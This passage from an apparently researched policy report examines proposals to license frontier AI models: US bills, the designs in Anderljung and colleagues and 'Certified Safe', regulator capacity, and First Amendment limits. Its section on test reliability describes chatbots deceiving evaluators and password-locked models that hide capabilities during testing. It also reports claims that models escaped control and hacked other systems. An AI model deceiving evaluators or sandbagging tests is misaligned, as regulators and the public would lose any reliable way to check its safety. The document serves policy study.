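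The definition of a covered model has a similar flaw. It includes only models that are "accessible to users in the United States", although the procedure is supposed to happen before users get access. A court would probably have read the bill in line with its purpose, but a developer trying to avoid the procedure could have argued that its unreleased model was not covered.

The bill was never enacted. It was introduced about two weeks before the end of that Congress, when unpassed bills expire, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists it as defunct.

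### The 2025 bill for compulsory testing

Hawley and Blumenthal again proposed regulating frontier models on September 29, 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

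The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, weights and design details. These duties would begin before training, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run of a covered system as a developer. The department would offer classified tests in which specialists as skilled as a sophisticated criminal or spy attack a model's safeguards, and would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

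Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. A violator would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, which was the maximum daily penalty in the Romney group's proposal.

The program would still not require approval, because developers would not need to pass the tests and the Secretary could not refuse a release. A developer that had cooperated fully could lawfully release a model days after receiving an alarming report. A pass mark would have been hard to write anyway, because the "adverse AI incidents" that the program would study range from terrorists turning a system into a weapon to a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets".

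In practice, the department might have been able to delay a release. The bill does not define when a developer has finished taking part, and it sets no deadline for a test. Officials worried about a model could keep asking for material, and a developer that refused would risk losing the right to deploy. A court might eventually side with the developer, because the requests would have to be necessary for the program, but a company with a launch planned for the same month might not want to wait for a ruling.

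Chemical Facility Security News's *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, reaches a similar conclusion. It says the department would get no regulatory oversight power, but calls the bill's mix of information requirements and penalties a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The post also notes that the bill contains no new funding. This could worsen delays, because a department with too few testers would take longer to test each model.

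The Romney group's Senate bill gave officials a veto but left the developer to run the evaluation, while Hawley and Blumenthal's provided for government testing without a veto. A law that combined government testing with a veto, and made the developer wait for a decision before deploying, would have been a deployment license.

Hawley and Blumenthal still kept licensing as a possibility. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have had to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have had to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including possible nationalization. The program would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Having the department gather evidence before Congress chose the license conditions makes sense if the main obstacle to a license is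 not knowing what to test for. But Congress would have had to pass a second law before any developer needed a license.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938* (2025), still listed that referral as the latest action.

A bill in the New York State Assembly's 2025–2026 session would require "high-risk advanced artificial intelligence systems" to be registered and licensed, create a code of ethical conduct, and prohibit some systems entirely.

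### Sanders and Casar's pause

Sanders, a Vermont independent, had already tried to force Congress to act. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), his March 2026 bill would have stopped the construction and upgrading of large AI data centers until Congress passed laws providing for federal safety review and other protections, but it would not have set up the review itself.

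His next bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, did. Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

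The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to regulate other advanced AI. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that they would also have to obtain a charter from the federal government and let regulators inspect their sites, question their employees and examine their AI systems without restriction. The charter resembles a license for the company, and the final approval is a license for the model.

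Development of the most advanced systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. If the Senate took a year to confirm a secretary, or Congress gave the department too little money to hire, the pause would last longer. Government inaction would have the opposite effect under the Romney group's bill. Opponents of AI development would therefore have a reason to delay the agency that was supposed to make it safe, while the companies would have a strong reason to want the agency running.

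The penalties are the harshest in any of these proposals. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction.

It is unclear how many existing models the bill would affect. Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," but Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Sanders's office had argued in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. If that is true, the ban, read strictly, could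 cover some existing models. The one-page summary also does not define the "advanced AI" whose development the bill would pause.

The bill's endorsers included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill had no number yet when its sponsors unveiled it, and Congress had not enacted it by December.

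### The proposals compared

Only the first four proposals in the table would have required a license for AI models.

| Kind | Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the developer must show or do | Penalty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | General-purpose models such as GPT-4; models for high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | Maintain risk, testing, data and incident programs | None specified for lacking a license | Apparently never became a licensing bill |
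| License | Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 and 2025 | High-concern systems | New federal agency | Satisfy officials under a set of rubrics; independent audits in the 2025 version | Civil liability; emergency powers | Still a model bill in April 2025 |
| License | Romney group's framework, April 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, plus broad capability or a sensitive purpose | Left open, with four options | Sufficient safeguards against four threats | None specified | Led to a bill without a license |
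| License, after a pause | Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary does not define | New cabinet department | Submit plans before development; get approval before release | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of charter | Unveiled September 23, 2026; not enacted |
| Veto without a license | Romney group's bill, December 2024 | As in its framework, for models accessible to US users | New office in the Department of Commerce | Evaluate the model and send in the results | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day | Expired with that Congress |
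| Mandatory test | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy runs the tests but cannot refuse a release | Take part and hand over material on request | At least $1 million a day | Still in committee in June 2026 |
| Agency without a license for AI models | Bennet's bill; Graham and Warren's bill, 2023 | Digital platforms | New commission | Nothing specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | Not enacted |

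## How would a license for frontier models have worked, and could its tests be trusted?

The licensing proposals in Congress left most of the procedure for a future regulator to design, but two research papers supplied much of the missing detail. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described what a developer should have to show before releasing a frontier model. In 2024, *Certified Safe* laid out a full approval process modeled on the FAA's certification of new aircraft. Both papers treat the lack of reliable tests as a serious obstacle.

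### Why decide before release?

The case for an early decision starts with the fact that a regulator can fine someone after a model leaks but cannot get the model back. In 2023, creating a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one cost vastly less, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of how quickly models spread. When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. The next month, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that the imitation was probably weaker than ChatGPT. The Stanford researchers took it offline because of its cost and concerns about safety, but the instructions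 for rebuilding it remained public.

A model's weights can also be stolen before its release. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research that found that even large investments in security might not stop a determined government from stealing them. A regulator that first checked security on the day of release could therefore be months late.

Anderljung and colleagues also argue that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users then find further abilities, as when they discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.

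This last point also counts against licensing, because a few hundred testers will miss some of what millions of users find, a difficulty Amodei had raised in the Senate. A license could account for this by having the developer release the model to a small group first, as long as the developer kept control of the weights.

### Permission to train

*Certified Safe* describes an approval process run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A company planning to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, would consult the agency informally while designing the model, then report how much computation it intended to use. Any model above 10^26 operations would need approval. The agency could also require approval for a slightly smaller model, or one with an unusual design.

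The company would then apply for permission to train. Its application would contain:

- the model's design and training data, and how the company planned to offer it to users
- a timetable showing how many operations each stage of training would take
- forecasts of what the model would be able to do at set points during training, with margins of error
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
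- evidence that the data centers could keep out the attackers likely to want the model

A board of agency officials and independent experts would check all this before training began. The forecasts would get the most attention, because the agency would use them to decide how much safety and security to require. Companies would have a reason to forecast accurately, since a company that forecast too much would pay for precautions it did not need, and one that forecast too little might have to stop halfway.

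Anderljung and colleagues ask for less at this stage. They want security and a risk assessment, and they mention a register of risks and incidents. Their version is easier to administer, but it gives officials less to compare with the results once training is under way.

In *Certified Safe*, the company would save and test copies of the model, known as checkpoints, throughout training. If the results fell outside the margins, it would have to revise its forecasts. If a model matched the best in the world after only a third of its training, with large gains still to come, the board could order a pause. This is the most useful part of the design for dealing with unexpected abilities, if the tests detect them.

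### Testing and the decision

While the model trained, the agency would write a list of requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The FAA already works this way, with exact requirements. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

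Requirements for an AI model would be harder to write. *Certified Safe* suggests a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social bias. For a model that can browse the internet by itself, it suggests requiring that the model reliably obey robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. An agency could measure both, but neither would show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that risk was the main reason for wanting a license. The paper does not attempt a full list of requirements, and says an adequate one would probably be longer than the paper itself.

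After training, the company would run the experiments. Testers would try to draw out the model's worst behavior with whatever tools its future users would have. Officials would observe some experiments and repeat a sample of them, preferably without telling the company which ones. They would have full access to the model and could add their own private tests. Where no single experiment could show whether the model met a requirement, the company would write a structured argument, based on several pieces of evidence, that the model was safe enough.

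A company whose model failed a requirement could still seek approval by offering more evidence, retraining the model and repeating many of the tests, or applying for a narrower release. Approval would come with a document listing the conditions of use, and any other deployment would be illegal. The conditions could include outside monitoring and a procedure for shutting the model down in an emergency.

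Anderljung and colleagues sketch how the decision might follow from the test results. The examples are theirs, from 2023.

| Assessment | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | Release it without further limits under these rules |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that can summarize large bodies of research but has no new insights | Release it with close monitoring and limits on who gets the weights; perhaps lift these after 12 months |
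| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Check customers' identities, restrict further training and prohibit some uses |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

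A regulator would probably spend much of its time on the second row, which lets officials admit they do not know without having to choose between a ban and an unrestricted release.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

In both designs, oversight continues after approval. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a light version of the risk assessment about every three months, because new tools and techniques can make an old model more capable. Developers would also repeat it before any large update. If the model moved into a higher risk category, they would have to tighten its safeguards promptly, and they would need the legal and technical ability to withdraw it at short notice. Anderljung and colleagues advise against using such models where a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless the user has a robust backup.

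In the process *Certified Safe* outlines, a company would take part in periodic tests, report incidents and admit inspectors instead of regularly renewing its approval. The agency could fine the company or suspend or revoke its approval. If the company retrained a model to fix a security flaw, it would notify the agency but normally keep the model available. This seems sensible, since taking the model offline for every repair would discourage repairs.

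### How safe is safe enough?

A regulator needs a standard to refuse a license fairly. For commercial space launches, the FAA allows at most one expected casualty per 10,000 launches from the main hazards. The FDA can draw on about a century of experience with harmful drugs. AI regulators had no comparable record. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell made this a central criticism in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). In a passage quoted in *Certified Safe*, they write that approval regulation belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks" that does not match AI.

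*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could operate four popular kinds of AI regulation: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It points out that licensing officials need criteria for granting and revoking a license, often before they have seen the product. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, concludes that licensing might be infeasible. A government would need a dedicated agency, rules on who qualifies and standards for testing, which the brief estimates would take "months, if not years" to establish.

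That was a strong argument against requiring licenses in 2023, but it is a weaker one against preparing for them, because the preparation would take just as long whenever a government started. Anderljung and colleagues warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules, and wanted governments to invest in standards and tests first. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill also put testing first and left recommendations on licensing for later.

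Advocates have also looked for standards that do not depend on a precise probability. One option is to require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and to deny a license to any model whose risk is still clearly unacceptable. Another is to break the safety argument into separate claims, estimate how likely each is to be true, and combine the estimates. Without a history of accidents, the combined estimate would mostly reflect the judgment of the experts who supplied the figures.

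Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if it significantly increased risk compared with what people could already do without the model. By that standard, a model that repeats a textbook's chapter on toxins would pass, but one that corrects a beginner's failed experiment might not. Even with good measurements, the regulator would still have to make a political choice about how much added risk to accept for the benefits.

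### What a passed test leaves open

Testers can show that a model is able to plan a cyberattack by getting it to produce a workable plan. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have asked in the wrong way. This is the most serious technical objection to licensing, because the regulator's approval depends on testers failing to find dangerous abilities.

An unsafe model could pass its tests for several reasons. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and users may later connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested. The tests can also be poor. *Certified Safe* cites 2024 research by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that found critical flaws in evaluations of AI agents, which are models that make decisions and carry out tasks. It also cites experiments in which chatbots deceived their evaluators, and a test result from such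 a model is poor evidence of how it will behave after release.

A company could also cheat. Volkswagen equipped 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Researchers have similarly "password-locked" language models, so that a model imitates a less capable one until someone enters the password. A dishonest company could submit the locked version for testing and release the unlocked one. Secret repeat tests would help only if officials could confirm that they were testing the same model the public used, and methods for doing so were still immature in 2024.

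Even honest and accurate tests may cover the wrong dangers. An agency has to list the ways a model could cause harm before it can test for them. Officials may assume that the worst future accident will resemble the worst past one, or overlook failures that are harmful only in combination. *Certified Safe* grades each obstacle to licensing as shallow, deep or "blurry" (nobody can yet tell how serious it is). It grades both writing a complete list and showing that a model satisfies it as deep problems, which could prevent effective approval unless much more research is done.

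The usual reply is to assume that the tests will miss something. Testers can give the model extra training and the best available tools to see what a skilled attacker might get out of it. The developer can add safeguards meant for a more capable model, and officials can test again after release. Outside testers also need enough time and access, since a shallow review can create false confidence, as Anderljung and colleagues warn. These measures make a pass more informative, but it still wouldn't prove that the model is safe. A license would therefore be better understood as permission to take a limited risk under stated conditions.

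### Thresholds that lose their meaning

Both designs use 10^26 operations as a possible starting point, and both papers acknowledge that the figure would become outdated. *Certified Safe* estimates that better algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that the computation a dollar could buy was doubling about every two years.

Over four years at these rates, the computation needed would halve six times, to 1/64 of the original amount, and the price of computation would halve twice, to a quarter. The same capability would then cost 1/256 as much, so matching a model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028. The paper cites a similar projection by Paul Scharre, of $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

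These trends would require opposite changes to the threshold. After four years, a model trained with only 1.6 × 10^24 operations could be as capable as one that had needed 10^26, so the agency would have to lower the threshold to review it. But cheaper computation would also let many more companies exceed 10^26, so the agency would have to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable. Any fixed threshold becomes even less reliable as computation shifts from training to use.

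Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold that falls automatically as newer models do better on standard tests. They also consider applying the rules only to models likely to be more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. That would track the danger more closely, but a new algorithm or better data can increase a model's capabilities in ways that are hard to predict before training. *Certified Safe* recommends several thresholds, with simple reporting at the lowest and full approval at the highest, and would let the agency adjust them.

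A license could control a capability only temporarily, in the first few models that had it, but that might give other people several years to prepare defenses. Once millions of people could afford to build such a model, Anderljung and colleagues expect that governments would have to put more effort into regulating its use and protecting against attacks.

### Use, internal use and published weights

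IBM's point that risk depends on use also applies to tests, because a developer often cannot tell what a customer intends. Both designs therefore set conditions on use, and the requirements in *Certified Safe* would vary with the setting. For example, a model for a company's own trusted staff might face fewer rules about bias than a public chatbot. Conditions on use are a reasonable answer when a company can see who its customers are and cut off their access.

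The company's own use of a model is harder to control. As soon as training ended, engineers could copy the model and use it internally while the official version went through testing. A slow review could make this worse by lengthening the period in which the company had a much more capable model than anyone else. *Certified Safe* rates secret internal use as another deep problem. Its process would require approval for internal deployment too, and would rely partly on protecting employees who reported violations. In Volkswagen's case, an employee told regulators about the software against his supervisors' instructions.

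Companies would also have a commercial reason to obey, because they have to replace their models frequently and would not want to anger an agency whose approval they would soon need again. Carpenter and Ezell describe the same incentive among drug companies. But this incentive would be weakest when a model promised an enormous advantage, and the agency would most need to know about such a model.

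*Certified Safe* expressed more confidence about secret training runs, grading them a shallow problem. It argued that few data centers could handle such a run and that their operators already had to report their capacity to the government. That grade now looks too optimistic, because the reporting requirement came from a Biden executive order that has since been revoked, and regulators still had no independent way to check developers' figures in 2026.

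Publishing a model's weights weakens almost every safeguard that applies after approval, so a regulator would have to test an open-weight model as a hostile user could modify it, with its safety training removed. A license requirement would also miss models just below the threshold, even though someone could download one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and train it past 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal rules for publishing models trained with as little as a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

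They also suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company that wants American customers has a reason to comply, but a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away has much less reason to, so a national license would do little to keep its models out.

### What imperfect tests would do in a year

How accurate the tests would have to be depends on how many models are dangerous and how much harm each mistake would do. The following figures are only an illustration.

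In a hypothetical licensing system, developers submit 20 models a year, of which one (5 percent) is dangerous. The agency's test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. On average, the agency would hold back 0.8 dangerous models a year and miss 0.2, or one every five years. It would also hold back 1.9 of the 19 safe models. Only about 30 percent of the 2.7 models it held back would be dangerous, even though the test sounds fairly accurate.

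If the developer would have released the dangerous model without a license, the license prevents 0.8 dangerous releases a year and causes 1.9 unnecessary delays. It is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, though a company whose model was among the 70 percent delayed unnecessarily would call the system a failure.

If each unnecessary delay costs $500 million, the break-even cost of a dangerous release is about $1.2 billion. If reviewing each of the 20 models costs a further $50 million in fees and lost time, the figure rises to about $2.4 billion. On these numbers, a release that did $1 billion in damage, the financial minimum for a stop order in Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, would not justify the license, but one that caused a pandemic easily would. Most of the dangerous models might never cause a disaster, so the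 break-even figure should be compared with the average damage per dangerous release. A 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage counts as $10 billion.

The next table leaves out the cost of routine reviews and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Dangerous models stopped per year | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held back | Break-even cost of a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
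| Original example | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 times a delay |
| Test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.8 times |
| Only 1% of models are dangerous | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.98 | 12.4 times |
| Stricter test: catches 95%, clears 70% of safe models | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.7 | 6 times |

The case for a license weakens more if dangerous models are rarer than if the test is much worse. Compared with the original test, the stricter one stops another 0.15 dangerous models a year and holds back another 3.8 safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 25 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Officials might well accept that ratio for an open-weight model that nobody could recall, but if the developer could switch the model off within an hour, they might prefer to use the milder test and watch the model closely after release.

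The example also assumes that the agency knows how good its test is. With one dangerous model a year, the agency could work for a decade without learning whether the test catches 80 percent of them or 50 percent, and it would discover some of its misses only after somebody was hurt. Password-locked models could help. Researchers could hide a known ability behind a password, give the model to testers who do not have the password, and count how often they find the ability. However, the testers' success rate with deliberately hidden abilities might not carry over to abilities that nobody had thought of.

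## Did governments have the staff, money and legal power to run a license?

In 2023 neither the American nor the British government had an office that could have run a licensing system for frontier AI. By 2026 both had teams that tested models, but neither could block a release. Governments could have funded more staff at fairly low cost, but they would have had more trouble finding experts willing to work for government pay, agreeing on standards and, in the United States, writing a statute that would survive in court.

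### How big the existing regulators are

The American team is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both are far smaller than the agencies that advocates of licensing cite as models. The figures below for those agencies are rounded.

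| Agency | Staff | Annual budget | Fees from industry | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | About 18,000 in 2023 | About $6.7 billion in 2023; about $7 billion in 2025 | Nearly half the budget | 6 to 10 months for a new drug |
| FAA, aviation safety branch | About 7,500 in 2023 | $1.6 billion in 2023; $1.7 billion in 2024 | Little; taxes on air travel pay much of the cost | Five to nine years for a new type of aircraft |
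| NRC | About 2,900 in 2023 | $927 million in 2023; $944 million in 2025 | More than four-fifths of the budget | Often three years or more; a 2025 executive order set a limit of 18 months |
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's in 2026 | No appropriation of its own in 2023; about $15 million in 2026 | None | No power to approve |
| UK AISI | One researcher in mid-2023; more than 100 technical staff by 2025 | £100 million to start in 2023; close to $90 million a year in 2026 | None | No power to approve |

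The comparison with the FDA and FAA makes the gap in resources look larger than it is. Products that the FDA regulates account for 20 percent of American consumer spending, according to *Certified Safe*, and the FAA's safety staff also inspect airlines and certify pilots. An AI regulator might review a few dozen frontier models a year.

CAISI's budget was still small for the work it already had. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) told the institute's advisory committee that the administration had asked Congress to raise the center's base budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. The same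 request would cut NIST's laboratory programs overall by more than $110 million.

IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimated that the center needed at least $26 million a year for a minimal version of its existing tasks and $84 million for all of them. Those tasks include testing models, tracking foreign AI and writing standards, but not licensing. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose bill would make CAISI permanent, thought the center would eventually need about $100 million. His bill provided $20 million, the most House rules allowed, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

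### Thirty releases a year

As an illustration, suppose developers submit 30 releases a year and each occupies 12 reviewers for six weeks. That comes to 2,160 person-weeks, so the agency would need about 47 reviewers if each works 46 weeks a year.

IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so 47 reviewers would cost about $16.5 million. Its ratios for support staff would add five to eight people, and its allowances for overhead, outside contracts and computing would bring the total to roughly $25 million. That is more than CAISI's 2026 budget but less than 0.5 percent of the FDA's.

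The agency could need more reviewers than the average for two reasons. AI companies often release models close together, and if eight arrived in the same six weeks, the agency would need 96 reviewers or a waiting list. Six weeks is also short for the process in *Certified Safe*, which begins before training. If the same 12 people followed each model for half a year, the agency would need about 203 reviewers, at a cost of $71 million before other expenses.

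Even that would be affordable if Congress let the agency charge fees. The FDA's fee for a new drug application with clinical data rose from about $3.2 million in fiscal 2023 to about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Charging the 2026 fee for thirty AI releases a year would raise about $140 million. The fee would be small for developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, though a regulator funded by fees may become too friendly with the companies that pay them.

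### Pay, computing, secure facilities and standards

Finding 47 qualified people is harder than funding their positions. IFP based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, but says senior researchers would need more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needed could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty". This might attract people who would never accept a government career, but they would take their knowledge of the tests with them when they left.

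Experience at an AI company can also become a political problem. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was CAISI's director for four days in April 2026. The White House had him removed after realizing where he had worked, according to a Washington Post account that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarizes. His successor left after three months. CAISI still had respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. A small office can evidently recruit a few such people, but running a license would require recruiting and keeping dozens.

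Computing could cost much more than it does in the illustration. IFP sets it at 8 percent of spending on staff and overhead, or only about $55,000 per model. That might pay for a standard set of questions, but it seems too little for a thorough search for a model's worst behavior. The developer could lend its own machines, but then it could watch the tests, which would make secret checks much harder.

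An agency that held a copy of a model's weights would also have to protect it from foreign spies, since every copy is another target. Tests involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons may require classified information, and IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help design the tests. These security needs are a practical argument for putting the work in the Department of Energy, as Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have done. The department already has secure facilities and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

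Standards are the hardest of these requirements to meet with more funding. The government can hire a hundred reviewers in a couple of years, but without an agreed pass mark, companies would have good reason to challenge any refusal. IFP describes testing models for hidden backdoors and resistance to attack as an open research problem. More money would speed up that research but would not guarantee a result by the time a license requirement took effect.

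### What happened when the FAA relied on Boeing

A regulator with too few experts can let the company's own employees do some of the checking. For decades, the FAA has authorized engineers at aircraft manufacturers to certify parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this program, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

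Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, the company extended MCAS to low-speed flight and gave it more power, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it. The FAA's training specialists, who didn't know about the extension, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Two MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

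Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A House committee also blamed the FAA, finding that the agency had delegated too much and had sometimes overruled its own experts in Boeing's favor. Congress tightened the system in December 2020. Among other changes, the FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets company employees certify a critical new design feature.

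The crashes happened because the FAA delegated work without knowing that the design had changed. Delegation alone does not explain them, since the FAA used it throughout a period when American commercial aviation was very safe, with two deaths between 2010 and 2024 by *Certified Safe*'s count. An AI agency that delegates could easily miss changes too, because a developer can give an approved model new tools or further training in days.

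An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to delegate testing to developers too. Independent auditors, as in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 model bill, would be somewhat better, although an auditor that the developer chooses and pays still has a reason to please it. Either way, the agency would need enough experts of its own to repeat the most important tests and to notice when a model had changed since approval.

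### Would the staff have followed the law?

Supporters of licensing reply that agencies hire the staff for a job only after they are given it. Their best evidence is UK AISI. The British government announced the institute's predecessor, a taskforce with £100 million, in the spring of 2023. That June the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The institute had about two dozen researchers by February 2024 and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. By mid-2026 it had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in major models released that year, and credited CAISI with none.

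A government can build a good testing team in about two years. But the British institute grew because ministers gave it money and attention, without a licensing law. The institute has never had to refuse a company permission to release a model, explain a refusal in writing or defend it in court. A licensing agency would need lawyers, appeals staff and inspectors as well as researchers.

CAISI's history suggests that a mandate achieves little without money. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a long list of tasks, though approving models was not among them, and the center's annual appropriation stayed at $10 million. In March, NIST (2026) presented CAISI's focus areas as helping Americans and foreigners adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and security.

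On this evidence, governments' limited capacity was a good reason to delay a license requirement for two or three years after the first serious funding, but not to rule one out. American law was a separate problem that more staff would not have solved.

### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of any rule that requires permission before someone speaks, which lawyers call a prior restraint. Whether a model license would be one depends on whether a model is speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided that.

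Mark and Scher give the fullest treatment of the question. They support approval regulation, and Scher works at MIRI, which wants strict limits on advanced AI, so their optimism about the outcome deserves some caution. Still, they are frank about how unsettled the law is. They divide a model into parts:

- **The training code is probably protected.** In *Bernstein*, a case from the 1990s, a researcher challenged a rule that required a license to export his encryption software. Lower courts sided with him because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. The ruling never became binding precedent, but another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).
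- **The weights are probably not protected.** They are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks.
- **The output is probably protected as the speech of the person using the model.** Readers also have a right to receive information. The Supreme Court recognized this in 1965, when it protected Americans who wanted foreign propaganda delivered by mail.

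This division makes a license for releasing weights easier to defend, although a company that publishes weights for researchers to study could argue that it is communicating with them. A rule on chatbots is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it affects what millions of people can ask and read. The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees, arguing that AI output is not protected speech.

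Even if code is speech, the government may regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs as partly expressive but upheld restrictions on it because they targeted its function. Courts have also upheld limits on nuclear simulation software and on files for making guns. A license aimed at models that break into computers or copy themselves would fit these cases fairly well.

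Requiring tests for help with biological weapons is harder to defend legally because the danger lies in the content of the model's answer, and courts apply their strictest standard to rules based on content. The government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. It sometimes meets this standard, as in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the danger of AI helping with biological weapons would compare well with the danger in that case, while some judges might find the risk of losing control over AI too speculative.

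By the same reasoning, a limit on persuasion would be more likely to fail in court than a limit on any other capability on Altman's 2023 list. A government that held back a model for being too persuasive would be regulating something very close to political speech.

### Safeguards that might save a license

A permit system can survive even when it covers protected speech. The Supreme Court set out the main conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, and applied some of them to city licenses for sexually oriented businesses in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990). Mark and Scher list four safeguards:

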